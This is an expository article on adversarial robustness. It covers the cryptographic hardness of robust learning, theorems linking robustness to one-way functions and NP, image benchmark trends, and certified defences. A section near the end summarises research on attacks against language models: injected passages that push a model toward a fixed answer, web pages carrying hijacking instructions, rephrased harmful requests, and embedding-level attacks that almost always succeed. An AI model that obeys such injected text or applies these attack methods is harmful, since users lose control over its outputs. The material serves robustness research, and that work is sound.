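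A fixed model fails against far weaker attackers. Let $S_E$ be the computation needed to evaluate the model on one input. The attack takes about $\sqrt S\cdot S_E$ computation, ignoring polynomial factors, and the theorem requires $S_E$ to be well below $\sqrt S$. This condition rules out using the active procedure itself as the fixed model. The active defender therefore succeeds because it can use more computation on each input, and it needs no secret information. A larger training budget for the fixed model only raises the level at which the attacker finds a mistake.

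### Collecting new examples after the attack

The task for training examples replaces steps of the calculation with digital signatures, and each example provides one new signature. An input at level $\ell$ includes a proof that somebody knows $\ell$ different signatures, and a valid answer proves knowledge of at least $\ell+\sqrt\ell$. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they don't reveal the signatures, so an attacker can't collect signatures from the published model.

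Suppose the defender trains on a million examples and keeps 250,000 signatures, and the attacker may draw at most 250,000 examples. The attacker can then produce inputs up to level 250,000, which need answers at level 250,500. When an input arrives, the active defender draws 4,000 new examples and extracts 500 new signatures from them. Together with the signatures it kept, these are exactly enough to answer at level 250,500. A fixed model trained on $K$ examples, by contrast, fails against an attacker who draws only about $\sqrt K$ examples, times a logarithmic factor.

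### Neither a defence nor a transferable attack

The earlier version of the paper conjectured that any task with an adversarial attack has a transferable one. The new theorem confirms a version of this for classification at a quadratic gap in budgets, but the computing-time task, which is generative, is a counterexample at slightly smaller gaps. Every fixed model for this task has an attack, so no ordinary defence exists. The active procedure, however, needs no training and only slightly more than $\sqrt S$ steps, and it correctly answers whatever an attacker with budget $S$ can produce. No single attack within budget $S$ therefore defeats all defenders with the smaller budget.

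The counterexample doesn't carry over to classification, because the defender could then detect the attack from disagreements between the active procedure and the published model. Whether classification tasks need the quadratic gap is still open.

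## What each separation implies about cryptography

Most of the separations described so far rest on unproven assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions. Two theorems go in the opposite direction, deriving hard problems from separations. The theorem by Degwekar and colleagues concerns tasks where learners lack the computing power to find a robust classifier, and the one by Garg and colleagues concerns classifiers that only an unbounded attacker can fool.

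| | Bounded learner | Bounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | A robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner finds one | A classifier's risk is noticeably lower against bounded attackers than against unbounded ones |
| Condition on the data | An efficient program generates the task and its examples | An efficient program generates the examples |
| Condition on attackers | One efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner | No efficient attacker does much better, even knowing the classifier |
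| Consequence | One-way functions exist | An efficient program can generate NP problems that no efficient algorithm solves |

### From a hard robust task to a one-way function

Suppose some robust classifier is right on at least 90% of the inputs in each class, whatever an attacker does within the budget. Suppose also that a single efficient attacker $P$ reduces every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy.

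Applying $P$ to random inputs from each class gives two distributions of altered inputs. The robust classifier outputs 1 on at least 90% of the altered inputs from class 1 and on at most 10% of those from class 0, so the distributions are far apart. But an efficient algorithm that could tell them apart well would be a classifier that $P$ fails to defeat. Cryptographers have long known how to get a one-way function from two distributions that are far apart but look alike to every efficient algorithm.

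The published proof stops there and leaves out a detail. In the pseudorandom-function task, anyone who knows the key can tell the altered classes apart. Someone who has seen only examples cannot, so the one-way function has to include the training sample. Let $f$ take as input all the random choices that select the task, the training sample $S$, a class $b$, and an example $x$ of that class, along with any random choices that $P$ makes, and let it output $(S,P(x))$.

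This output still contains enough information to determine $b$ about 90% of the time. If the program that selects the task uses $r$ random bits, there are at most $2^r$ tasks, so by the finite-list theorem, a number of examples proportional to $r$ is enough for a learner with unlimited time.

Suppose that one-way functions do not exist. By a theorem that Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989, an efficient algorithm can then take a typical output of $f$ and choose almost uniformly among all the inputs that lead to it. Each such input includes a class $b'$. If $b=1$ has probability $p$ given $(S,P(x))$, then $b'=1$ also has probability $p$, so $b'$ is correct with probability

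$$\mathbb E\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(2p-1)^2\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2 ,$$

where $\alpha=\mathbb E|2p-1|$ measures how far apart the two classes are. Here $\alpha$ is about 0.8, which gives an accuracy of about 82%. The inversion algorithm is therefore an efficient learner that beats the supposed limit of 60%, which is a contradiction. Inverting many times and taking the majority of the answers brings the accuracy close to 90%, so any constant gap between the best possible accuracy and that of efficient learners is enough.

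This argument never runs the robust classifier, so it also covers tasks whose only robust classifiers are inefficient.

### Why the data must be easy to generate

A one-way function has to be easy to compute, so an efficient program must be able to generate the task and its examples. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their overview but not in the formal theorem. Without it, the theorem would imply that one-way functions exist, and hence that P differs from NP, because their task with an encoded random function meets all the other conditions without any unproven assumption. But that task fails this condition, since no efficient program can generate examples of it.

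Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with a transferable attack yields two distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish, provided that the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's. Here too, sampling from the distributions requires access to examples of the task, so the researchers do not know whether pseudorandom generators follow.

### When public-key encryption follows

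Some hard robust tasks also give a form of public-key encryption. The receiver generates a task and an efficient robust classifier for it, publishes a training sample, and keeps the classifier secret. To send a bit $b$, the sender generates a new example of class $b$ and applies $P$. The receiver runs the robust classifier on the result.

The code with planted parity checks works this way. In the earlier example with 80,000-bit codewords, the sender picks a random codeword, flips all of its bits if $b=1$, and then flips 31 random bits. This noise changes the results of at most 961 of the 10,000 secret checks, or 31 for each flipped bit. The receiver therefore sees at most 961 failed checks for a 0 and at least 9,039 for a 1. (As before, real security would need much longer codewords.)

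This requires more than a task that is hard to learn robustly. The sender must generate new examples after seeing the published ones, which is impossible in the pseudorandom-function task. The receiver also needs a way to generate the task and its robust classifier together. Degwekar and colleagues point out that this may not be possible for a naturally occurring task.

### From a gap between attackers to hard NP problems

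In their theorem, Garg and colleagues assume that an efficient learner produces a classifier $h$ that bounded attackers fool with probability at most $\alpha$ and unbounded attackers fool with probability at least $\beta$. They also assume that $\beta-\alpha$ is at least one over some polynomial in the input size.

To generate a hard problem, train $h$, draw a fresh example $(x,y)$, and write the statement "$z$ is within the budget of $x$, and $h(z)\neq y$" as a Boolean formula in the bits of $z$. The Cook–Levin theorem makes this possible for any condition that an efficient program can check. (If the classifier can output $\star$, the formula also has to reflect the rules of the game for that symbol.)

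For example, let $h$ output 1 when $z_3=1$ and at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 1. Suppose the input is 001, its label is 0, and the attacker may flip one bit. The formula simplifies to

$$(z_1\vee z_2)\wedge z_3\wedge(\neg z_1\vee\neg z_2),$$

and its solutions, 101 and 011, are the two successful perturbations. For the input 000, an attacker would need two flips, so the corresponding formula has no solution.

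A random formula of this kind has a solution with probability at least $\beta$. Any efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most about $\alpha$, because otherwise a bounded attacker could write down the formula, solve it and win too often.

These problems are only moderately hard, and many of them may have no solution. Garg and colleagues fix both defects by combining formulas. For $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, their construction combines 6,250 independent formulas and requires solutions to at least 30% of them. On average at least half have solutions, so the probability that the combined problem has no solution is below $10^{-100}$.

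Suppose an efficient algorithm solves the combined problem with probability $p$. We can hide a new formula at a random place among 6,249 others. Whenever the algorithm succeeds, it solves at least 30% of the formulas, so it solves the hidden one with probability at least $0.3p$. That probability can't exceed 0.1, so $p$ is at most 1/3. The construction requires solutions to many independent combined problems. Solutions to all of them almost always exist, but by a standard theorem on repeated puzzles, the probability that an efficient algorithm finds them all is negligible.

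The proof also requires that the attacker have a full description of $h$, because the formula contains one. The game that Garg and colleagues define only lets attackers submit inputs to $h$, and this restriction can stop a bounded attacker. Suppose each input consists of $2n+1$ copies of the label followed by $n$ zeros. The learner picks a secret $n$-bit password and outputs a classifier that takes the majority of the copies, but reverses its answer if the last $n$ bits are the password. With a budget of $n$ flips, an unbounded attacker can always find the password and insert it. For $n=128$, a bounded attacker who makes a billion queries finds it with probability about $3\times10^{-30}$.

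This gap requires no unproven assumption, so it can't imply that NP contains hard problems. The formula is easy to solve because the password appears in the description of $h$. The theorem therefore holds only if the classifier resists bounded attackers who know its full description. The signature-based classifiers meet this condition because they contain no secrets.

### Why hard NP problems may not give one-way functions

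A one-way function $f$ lets us generate a hard problem together with its solution, by choosing $r$ and publishing $f(r)$. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2019) explains that the converse also holds. If a program generates hard problems with their solutions, the function that maps the program's random choices to the problem is one-way.

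In the proof for bounded learners, whoever applies $P$ to an example knows the solution, which is the class the example came from. In the proof for bounded attackers, whoever writes down the formula knows the classifier and the input but not a successful perturbation. Signatures are a special case, because whoever generates an input has its signing key and can also sign an altered version.

Garg and colleagues asked whether computational robustness implies one-way functions in general. The question appears to be open, and there is good reason to expect it to be difficult. A variant of the password example uses a solution to a hard formula in place of the password. Each input contains many copies of the label, an error-correcting encoding of a new formula $\varphi$, and a block of zeros long enough to hold a solution. The classifier reverses its answer if the block solves $\varphi$. If the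 label and the formula have enough redundancy, an attacker can cause an error only by solving $\varphi$. An unbounded attacker can do this, but a bounded one can't, even with the classifier's full description.

So any efficient source of hard NP problems gives a gap between attackers, and any such gap gives a source of hard NP problems. A positive answer would prove that hard NP problems of this kind always imply one-way functions. Whether they do is arguably the most important open problem in the foundations of cryptography, according to Pass and Venkitasubramaniam. The classifier here is contrived, since it would be robust if it ignored the last block. The answer could differ for tasks where every accurate classifier has such a gap.

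"Pessiland" is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. *Quantum Pessiland* (Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2026) describes how Wee constructed an artificial version of it. In Wee's world, programs can ask whether a random permutation $\pi$ maps $u$ to $v$, but they have no quick way to compute $\pi$. They can also call an oracle that solves every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. Finding the $u$ that $\pi$ maps to a given $v$ is hard because almost every guess gets the answer "no". But a candidate one-way function also gets "no" to almost every query, so removing its queries would change almost nothing, and the PSPACE oracle can then invert it.

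The contrived classifier also works in Wee's world, with $v$ in place of $\varphi$ and $u$ as its solution. A proof that computational robustness implies one-way functions would therefore have to use methods that fail in that world. Chen and colleagues constructed similar worlds in which NP problems are hard even for quantum computers, but almost no quantum cryptography is possible.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved the weaker result that if hard NP problems exist, then either one-way functions exist or there are hard search problems in which every instance has a solution. This holds apart from a technicality about input lengths.

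### Failures of robustness that the theorems do not cover

The theorem for bounded learners requires a single attacker $P$ that works against every efficiently learned classifier. But many attacks on neural networks use the gradients of the network under attack, so they produce different perturbations for different networks. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether a task implies any cryptography if its only attacks are tailored to each classifier in this way.

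A game-theoretic argument can partly remove the dependence on the classifier. For every time limit $T$, it gives one attacker that defeats all classifiers with running time up to $T$. However, this attacker's own running time may be a larger polynomial in $T$. Since $f$ includes a run of the attacker, computing $f$ could take longer than the $T$ steps for which it is known to resist inversion. The transferable attacks of Gluch and colleagues have a similar drawback, because they need about the square of the defender's computing power. They also allow arbitrary inputs instead of small perturbations.

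The theorem also requires every efficient learner to fail, with any polynomial number of examples. It is not enough that all known training methods fail, that learners lack data which a larger collection would supply, or that a robust learner's running time is an impractical polynomial. The hardness result for degree-2 threshold functions doesn't meet this requirement either, because it covers only proper learners, and a nearest-neighbour rule solves the same tasks.

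Even if every efficient learner fails, each may fail on a different task. This can happen with the tasks that Gourdeau and colleagues build from a class that is hard to PAC learn, even though a single attacker, which sets the last bit to 0, works on all of them. Their construction also works in Xiao's imaginary world, which has no one-way functions. So a hard family of robust tasks need not yield one-way functions, even when one attacker works against every learner.

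The theorem for bounded attackers also applies only when an efficient program can check whether a perturbation is within the budget. A program can easily count flipped bits or compute a distance in a norm, but no exact test is known for "any change that a person would not notice". Even if all known attacks on a classifier fail, the theorem may not apply to it, because an efficient attack may exist that nobody has found.

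## Whether these constructions explain the vulnerability of real networks

Classifying encoded pseudorandom functions has no practical use. Researchers study adversarial examples mostly in image classifiers and, more recently, language models, and they disagree about whether the hard tasks are relevant to these models. Bubeck and colleagues thought that computational limits could well be the cause of real networks' vulnerability. Degwekar and colleagues doubted it, although they had constructed several of the hard tasks themselves.

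### The argument by elimination

Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence that a robust image classifier exists, and their theorems suggest that a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. Real networks may therefore be vulnerable either because finding such a classifier is computationally hard or because nobody has discovered an algorithm that finds it. The pancake task shows that such computational barriers are possible. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples "may be an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms".

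Eliminating other explanations gives no reason to prefer a computational barrier over an undiscovered algorithm. The pancake task doesn't help much in deciding between them, because Bubeck and colleagues designed it to be hard and it has little in common with photographs. The theorems also don't quite rule out a shortage of data in practice, since their bounds on sample size are far larger than the usual image datasets.

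### Cryptography in photographs

Degwekar and colleagues prove a converse theorem showing that a task that is hard in their sense can be used to build a one-way function and sometimes public-key encryption. They would find it "very surprising" if a natural task such as image classification could be used to build either. So their optimistic interpretation is that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find one, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

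This would be surprising. If attacked photographs of cats were hard to tell from attacked photographs of dogs in this sense, anyone could send a secret bit by photographing a cat or a dog and applying the attack. Any person could read the bit at a glance, but no program could do better than guessing.

This is close to a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from programs. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues proposed treating CAPTCHAs as a kind of cryptography based on a hard problem in artificial intelligence instead of factoring. Programs can now read the distorted letters in most early CAPTCHAs. This history gives some support to Degwekar and colleagues, although distorted letters are not adversarial perturbations.

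They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover attacks tailored to a single network. Most attacks on real networks are of this kind, so image classification could have a computational barrier without yielding any cryptography.

### What human vision shows

Both sides rely on human vision, and Degwekar and colleagues go a step further by treating people as *efficient* robust classifiers. In one sense this is reasonable. A brain has a finite number of neurons and recognises an object in a fraction of a second, so a robust classifier for photographs is probably not too slow to run. (Polynomial time describes how running time grows with the input, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single brain.)

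It is less clear how robust people are. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10. They attacked their best network by changing each pixel value (on a 0 to 255 scale) by up to 8, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team then classified these 2,629 attacked images and got about 64% right on average. If people would also get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on all the attacked images is about 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for the network.

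Many of the human errors are understandable. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or produced what looks like an object of another class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts any label other than the original as an error, even on these images. When the invalid images are excluded, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

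Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure does not measure robust risk, because the attack targeted the network and not the people. By the same calculation, the language model GPT-4 has an accuracy of 85.3% on the same test, well above that of the network under attack. Yet *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that another set of images, optimised with twice the pixel budget against a different model, fooled GPT-4's vision version 45% of the time. A high score on images made for another classifier is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

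People may seem robust partly because no attacker has anything like a full description of a person's brain, which a direct attack would need. The evidence therefore shows at most that people are computationally robust. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small perturbations computed with an adversarially trained network can change what people see in larger photographs, so better attacks on people may well exist.

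Even a perfectly robust brain would not show that robust classifiers are easy to learn, because evolution might have given people the equivalent of the key in the pseudorandom-function task. Someone who holds that key can classify robustly, but no efficient learner can. However, natural selection works through small improvements and would be unlikely to find a cryptographic key, because a guess with 127 of 128 bits right is normally as useless as a random one. If evolution did find a robust way to see, it was probably not hidden as a key is, which favours Degwekar and colleagues.

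### Features that predict the label but break easily

Several other explanations of adversarial examples don't require a hard computational problem. One is a shortage of training data, as in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. Another, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks learn to use these patterns because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label.

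In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10 and chose a random target class for each. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks badly mislabelled, since a picture of a dog may have the label "ship". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations connected the training images to their labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class of real photographs.

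In a harder version, the new label was always the class after the original one in a fixed list. A network that relied on the visible content of the images would then consistently learn wrong answers, but the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

The label-revealing coordinate of the cryptographic tasks is an extreme case of such a pattern. The explanation is therefore compatible with a computational barrier, since it accounts for the fragility of ordinary networks but leaves open whether an efficient learner could do without the fragile patterns. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that it could. Ilyas and colleagues generated images that kept only the patterns an adversarially trained network relies on, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly accurate and noticeably robust network. In the cryptographic tasks, by contrast, an efficient learner has nothing it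 can use once the label-revealing coordinate is removed.

### Networks that are too small to be smooth

Bubeck and Sellke's explanation from 2021 concerns the size of the network. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance in the input. A small $L$ gives some protection against small perturbations. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions so closely that it also fits part of the noise in their labels. Under fairly general conditions on the inputs and the network,

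$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most random inputs, so any given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the noise in $n$ labels with probability only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ essentially different functions. For one of them to match the noise, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, whereas fitting them at all takes only about $n$.

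For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 150 million. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has more than twice that many parameters and still fails on a quarter of the attacked images. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a necessary condition, but it means that size alone can't account for the remaining errors on this dataset. The theorem also applies to learners with unlimited computing time, since it restricts which networks can be smooth, regardless of how they are found.

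### Training that settles on a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that gradient training can end at a fragile network even when a robust one of the same type exists. A linear classifier shows the effect in simplified form. Take $m$ training inputs $x_i$ of length $\sqrt d$, all perpendicular to one another, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. Gradient descent on a standard loss converges in direction to the linear classifier with the largest margin, which has weights

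$$w=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i .$$

Here $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle=1$ for every example, and $w$ has length $\sqrt{m/d}$, so every example is at distance $\sqrt{d/m}$ from the boundary. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000$, this distance is about 3.2. But any two of these inputs are about 141 apart, so a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example still classifies them correctly after any perturbation shorter than about 70.

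The linear classifier is fragile because its weights sum contributions from all the examples. A perturbation along $w$ moves the input slightly in a thousand directions at once, and the effects add up. No linear classifier does better on these data, so in this simplified version the fragility comes from the model rather than the training.

Vardi and colleagues proved their theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges towards a network that a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ can fool, even though a network of the same kind with, for example, a separate hidden unit for each training example can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Gradient flow tends towards a large margin in the space of weights,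 which is different from a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

This first result is about robustness on the training examples. In 2023 Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for new inputs when the data form well-separated clusters. The trained network is accurate on clean inputs but vulnerable to attack, even though a robust network exists.

Later work showed that simple changes to the network or its training can remove the problem. Min and Vidal proved in 2024 that on similar clustered data, gradient flow finds a robust network if the activation is a suitable power of the ReLU instead of the ReLU itself. Binghui Li and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to average the features of different clusters in the same class, and that training with a separate label for each cluster can prevent this.

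The barrier is therefore specific to one algorithm applied to one kind of network. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues describes the end point of that algorithm, so its proof needs no unproven assumption and would hold even if P equalled NP. The theorem does not cover adversarial training, which is a different algorithm. A cryptographic hardness result covers every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented, but it has to assume that some problem is hard.

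### How robust accuracy has grown

Most measurements of robustness on images use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after all four. It is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where these fail. The leaderboard RobustBench collects the results. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value, they have developed as follows:

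| Year | Network | Training images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
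| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | 95.8% | 75.0% |

All the networks except the one in the top row used adversarial training. The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, and is not on the leaderboard. RobustBench also lists MeanSparse, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.1%, below the score of the network that MeanSparse modifies.

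The synthetic images help separate the need for data from the need for computation. The generator behind the 2023 result had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and RobustBench lists that network as using no extra data. With the same real images and the same architecture, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% in 2020 to 70.7% in 2023. Better training methods account for part of the increase, but none of it came from new photographs. The original images evidently contained much more information about robust classification than earlier methods had extracted. This supports the claim of Bubeck and colleagues that examples are not the main bottleneck. It also shows that feasible computation can extract some of that information.

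Larger models and longer training both help. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a mid-sized vision transformer reached 71.3%. A larger one trained on the same schedule reached 72.2%, and the mid-sized one reached 72.5% with three times as much training. The larger model reached the final 75.0% with five times as much training. Judging by the reported training speeds, that run took about 16 times as long as the first, so each doubling of training time added a little under one percentage point on average.

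Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to a large set of such experiments. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, the loss under attack is about

$$\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E ,$$

where $E$ is the part that no amount of scaling removes. (The full version also takes the quality of the synthetic images into account.) The best use of a larger computing budget is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Even with perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the human estimate.

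Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The network that reached 73.7% took a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, but it suggests that scaling up 2024 methods is not a practical way to reach human-level robustness.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4 out of 255. Wang and colleagues (2024) improved the record by 11.4 percentage points in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a much larger network on far more images. According to Zaremba and colleagues, the network has about a billion parameters, was trained on about five billion examples, and reaches 71% robust accuracy and 83.9% accuracy without an attack. The leaderboard does not include this network. The best ImageNet entry listed there in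 July 2026 had 62.1% robust accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). That entry uses the MeanSparse modification, so an adapted attack might lower the figure.

Progress on these benchmarks seems to have slowed, or at least fewer people report it. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Robust networks are also still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, on average by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the budget of 8/255 and by 8.5 points on ImageNet. Training against one kind of perturbation does not protect against all others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions earlier experiments in which changes of hue and saturation alone reduced the accuracy of some CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%.

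### Language models that reason for longer

Increasing size alone has not reliably made language models more robust. Zaremba and colleagues instead varied *inference-time computation*, the amount of reasoning a trained model does before it answers. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarial training for the tasks.

In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, for example by filling it with many sample problems whose answer was always 42. Longer passages worked better, but for a passage of any fixed length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings where a web page contained instructions meant to hijack the model.

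More reasoning didn't help noticeably when an attacker could rephrase requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. If the attacker removes the obvious bad intent from a question, answering it may no longer break any rule. More computation can't fix this, because the rules don't clearly define the correct answer. However, human attackers needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest reasoning level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

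Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) reproduced part of this with open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the reasoning limit of the model QwQ-32B from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of injected instructions that it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. If the attacker can read or exploit the reasoning, longer reasoning can be harmful, because each additional step is another chance to reveal a secret or write something dangerous. For the model R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning texts without such content fell from about 90% to below 20% on the prompt-injection test as the reasoning got longer.

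Attacks on images are harder to counter with more reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that in experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, more reasoning reduced the success rate of image attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. On the same set of images, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained model from 62% to 73%, but raised that of the much larger Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which had no such training, only from 27% to 27.5%. Another reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after the researchers had made its image encoder more robust.

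These experiments concern the computation needed to run a robust model more than the computation needed to find one. They also limit the attacker. When Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker with full access to the model replace words with arbitrary numerical vectors and optimise them, a few vectors were enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time. The falling success rates are therefore weak evidence of robustness against an unbounded attacker.

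### What a cryptographic barrier would look like

Suppose the learner in the pseudorandom-function task can try a trillion 128-bit keys. It finds the right one with probability about $3\times10^{-27}$. A million times as much computing raises this to $3\times10^{-21}$, but robust accuracy is still 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy would stay at that level for any feasible amount of computing, and would jump only if someone found the key or a flaw in the function.

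Measurements on images are very different. Guessing gives 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, while the best networks reach about 75% and 71% and have improved steadily with more data, larger models and more computation. The 0% robust accuracy of ordinary networks is not evidence of a barrier, since ordinary training does not aim for robustness.

RobustBench also includes a small network from 2020 for which a verification method proves that no perturbation within the budget succeeds on 32.24% of the test images, more than three times the level of guessing. The AutoAttack figures could be far too high because AutoAttack misses some successful perturbations, but the verified result doesn't depend on the skill of any attacker. An efficient algorithm found the network, so CIFAR-10 as a whole is not hard in the sense of Degwekar and colleagues.

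A barrier could still affect part of the task. Perhaps telling ships from frogs is easy, but telling some cats from some dogs is as hard as breaking a code. If a network were perfect on most images and could only guess on the rest, a robust accuracy of 75% would mean that it was guessing on about 28% of all images. The invalid images explain some of these errors, but not all. Continued progress reduces the share of images that could be hard in this way, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

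Steady gains are also compatible with a milder barrier, in which robustness is always possible but eventually takes too much computation. For example, learning halfspaces with arbitrary label noise and Gaussian inputs seems to take time of about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error. With $d=100$ and constants ignored, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.4 increases the number of steps from $10^8$ to about $3\times10^{12}$, and reducing it to 0.3 increases the number to about $10^{22}$. Accuracy would improve steadily with more computation but with ever smaller returns, much as on CIFAR-10.

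The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues implies that the compute required grows more slowly, but their experiments cover too narrow a range to rule out faster growth. A more basic problem is that the theory describes how compute grows with input size, while every CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32$ pixels, so results on CIFAR-10 can't show whether that growth is polynomial. The results also depend on the methods in use. Between 2018 and 2020, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 13 points without extra images, partly because researchers found better ways to train.

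## Safety guarantees that assume a bounded attacker

AutoAttack and similar tests measure how a classifier performs against existing attacks. Anyone who relies on the classifier for safety also needs to know how it performs against attacks nobody has tried. Cryptographers handle this with guarantees that limit the success of every attacker with given resources, and the same kind of guarantee makes sense for classifiers.

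### What the guarantee would say

Under a complete guarantee, an attacker would win with probability at most $p$ if they perform at most $T$ operations, submit at most $q$ inputs to the classifier and change the attacked input by at most $\rho$. The guarantee would hold unless someone can solve a specific, named problem with about the same effort.

The signature construction of Garg and colleagues shows where such numbers could come from. Its attacker can win only through the classifier's ordinary error $\alpha$ or by forging a signature. The proof turns the attacker into a forger that runs it once and answers its queries by running the classifier. If one classification takes $t$ operations, then up to small overheads

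$$p=\alpha+\varphi(T+qt),$$

where $\varphi(N)$ is the highest probability of forging a signature with $N$ operations.

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of unaltered inputs, and let $T=2^{80}$, $q=2^{30}$ and $t=2^{35}$. The queries then take $2^{65}$ operations, which is negligible next to $T$. If the best forger's chance of success is $N/2^{128}$, as designers of a 128-bit scheme typically assume, $\varphi$ is about $2^{-48}$, or $4\times10^{-15}$, so the attack adds practically nothing to the 1% error. With the 80,000-bit encoded key of the earlier example, this holds for budgets of up to 10,000 flips. The attacker's $2^{80}$ operations are roughly a thousand times what Bartoldson and colleagues needed to train their best network.

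All of this is proved except the value of $\varphi$, which is an estimate based on failed attempts to forge signatures.

### Certificates and tests

Existing certificates prove that no perturbation within a certain radius of an input changes the label, however much computing power the attacker has. This guarantee is stronger than one that assumes a bounded attacker, but it covers a smaller set of changes.

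Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, can certify large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Let $P$ be the probability of that label, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the probability of the label is still at least

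$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P)-r/\sigma\big),$$

and the worst case is a network whose decision boundary is a hyperplane. The label keeps its majority as long as $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $P=0.99$, the certified radius is 1.16.

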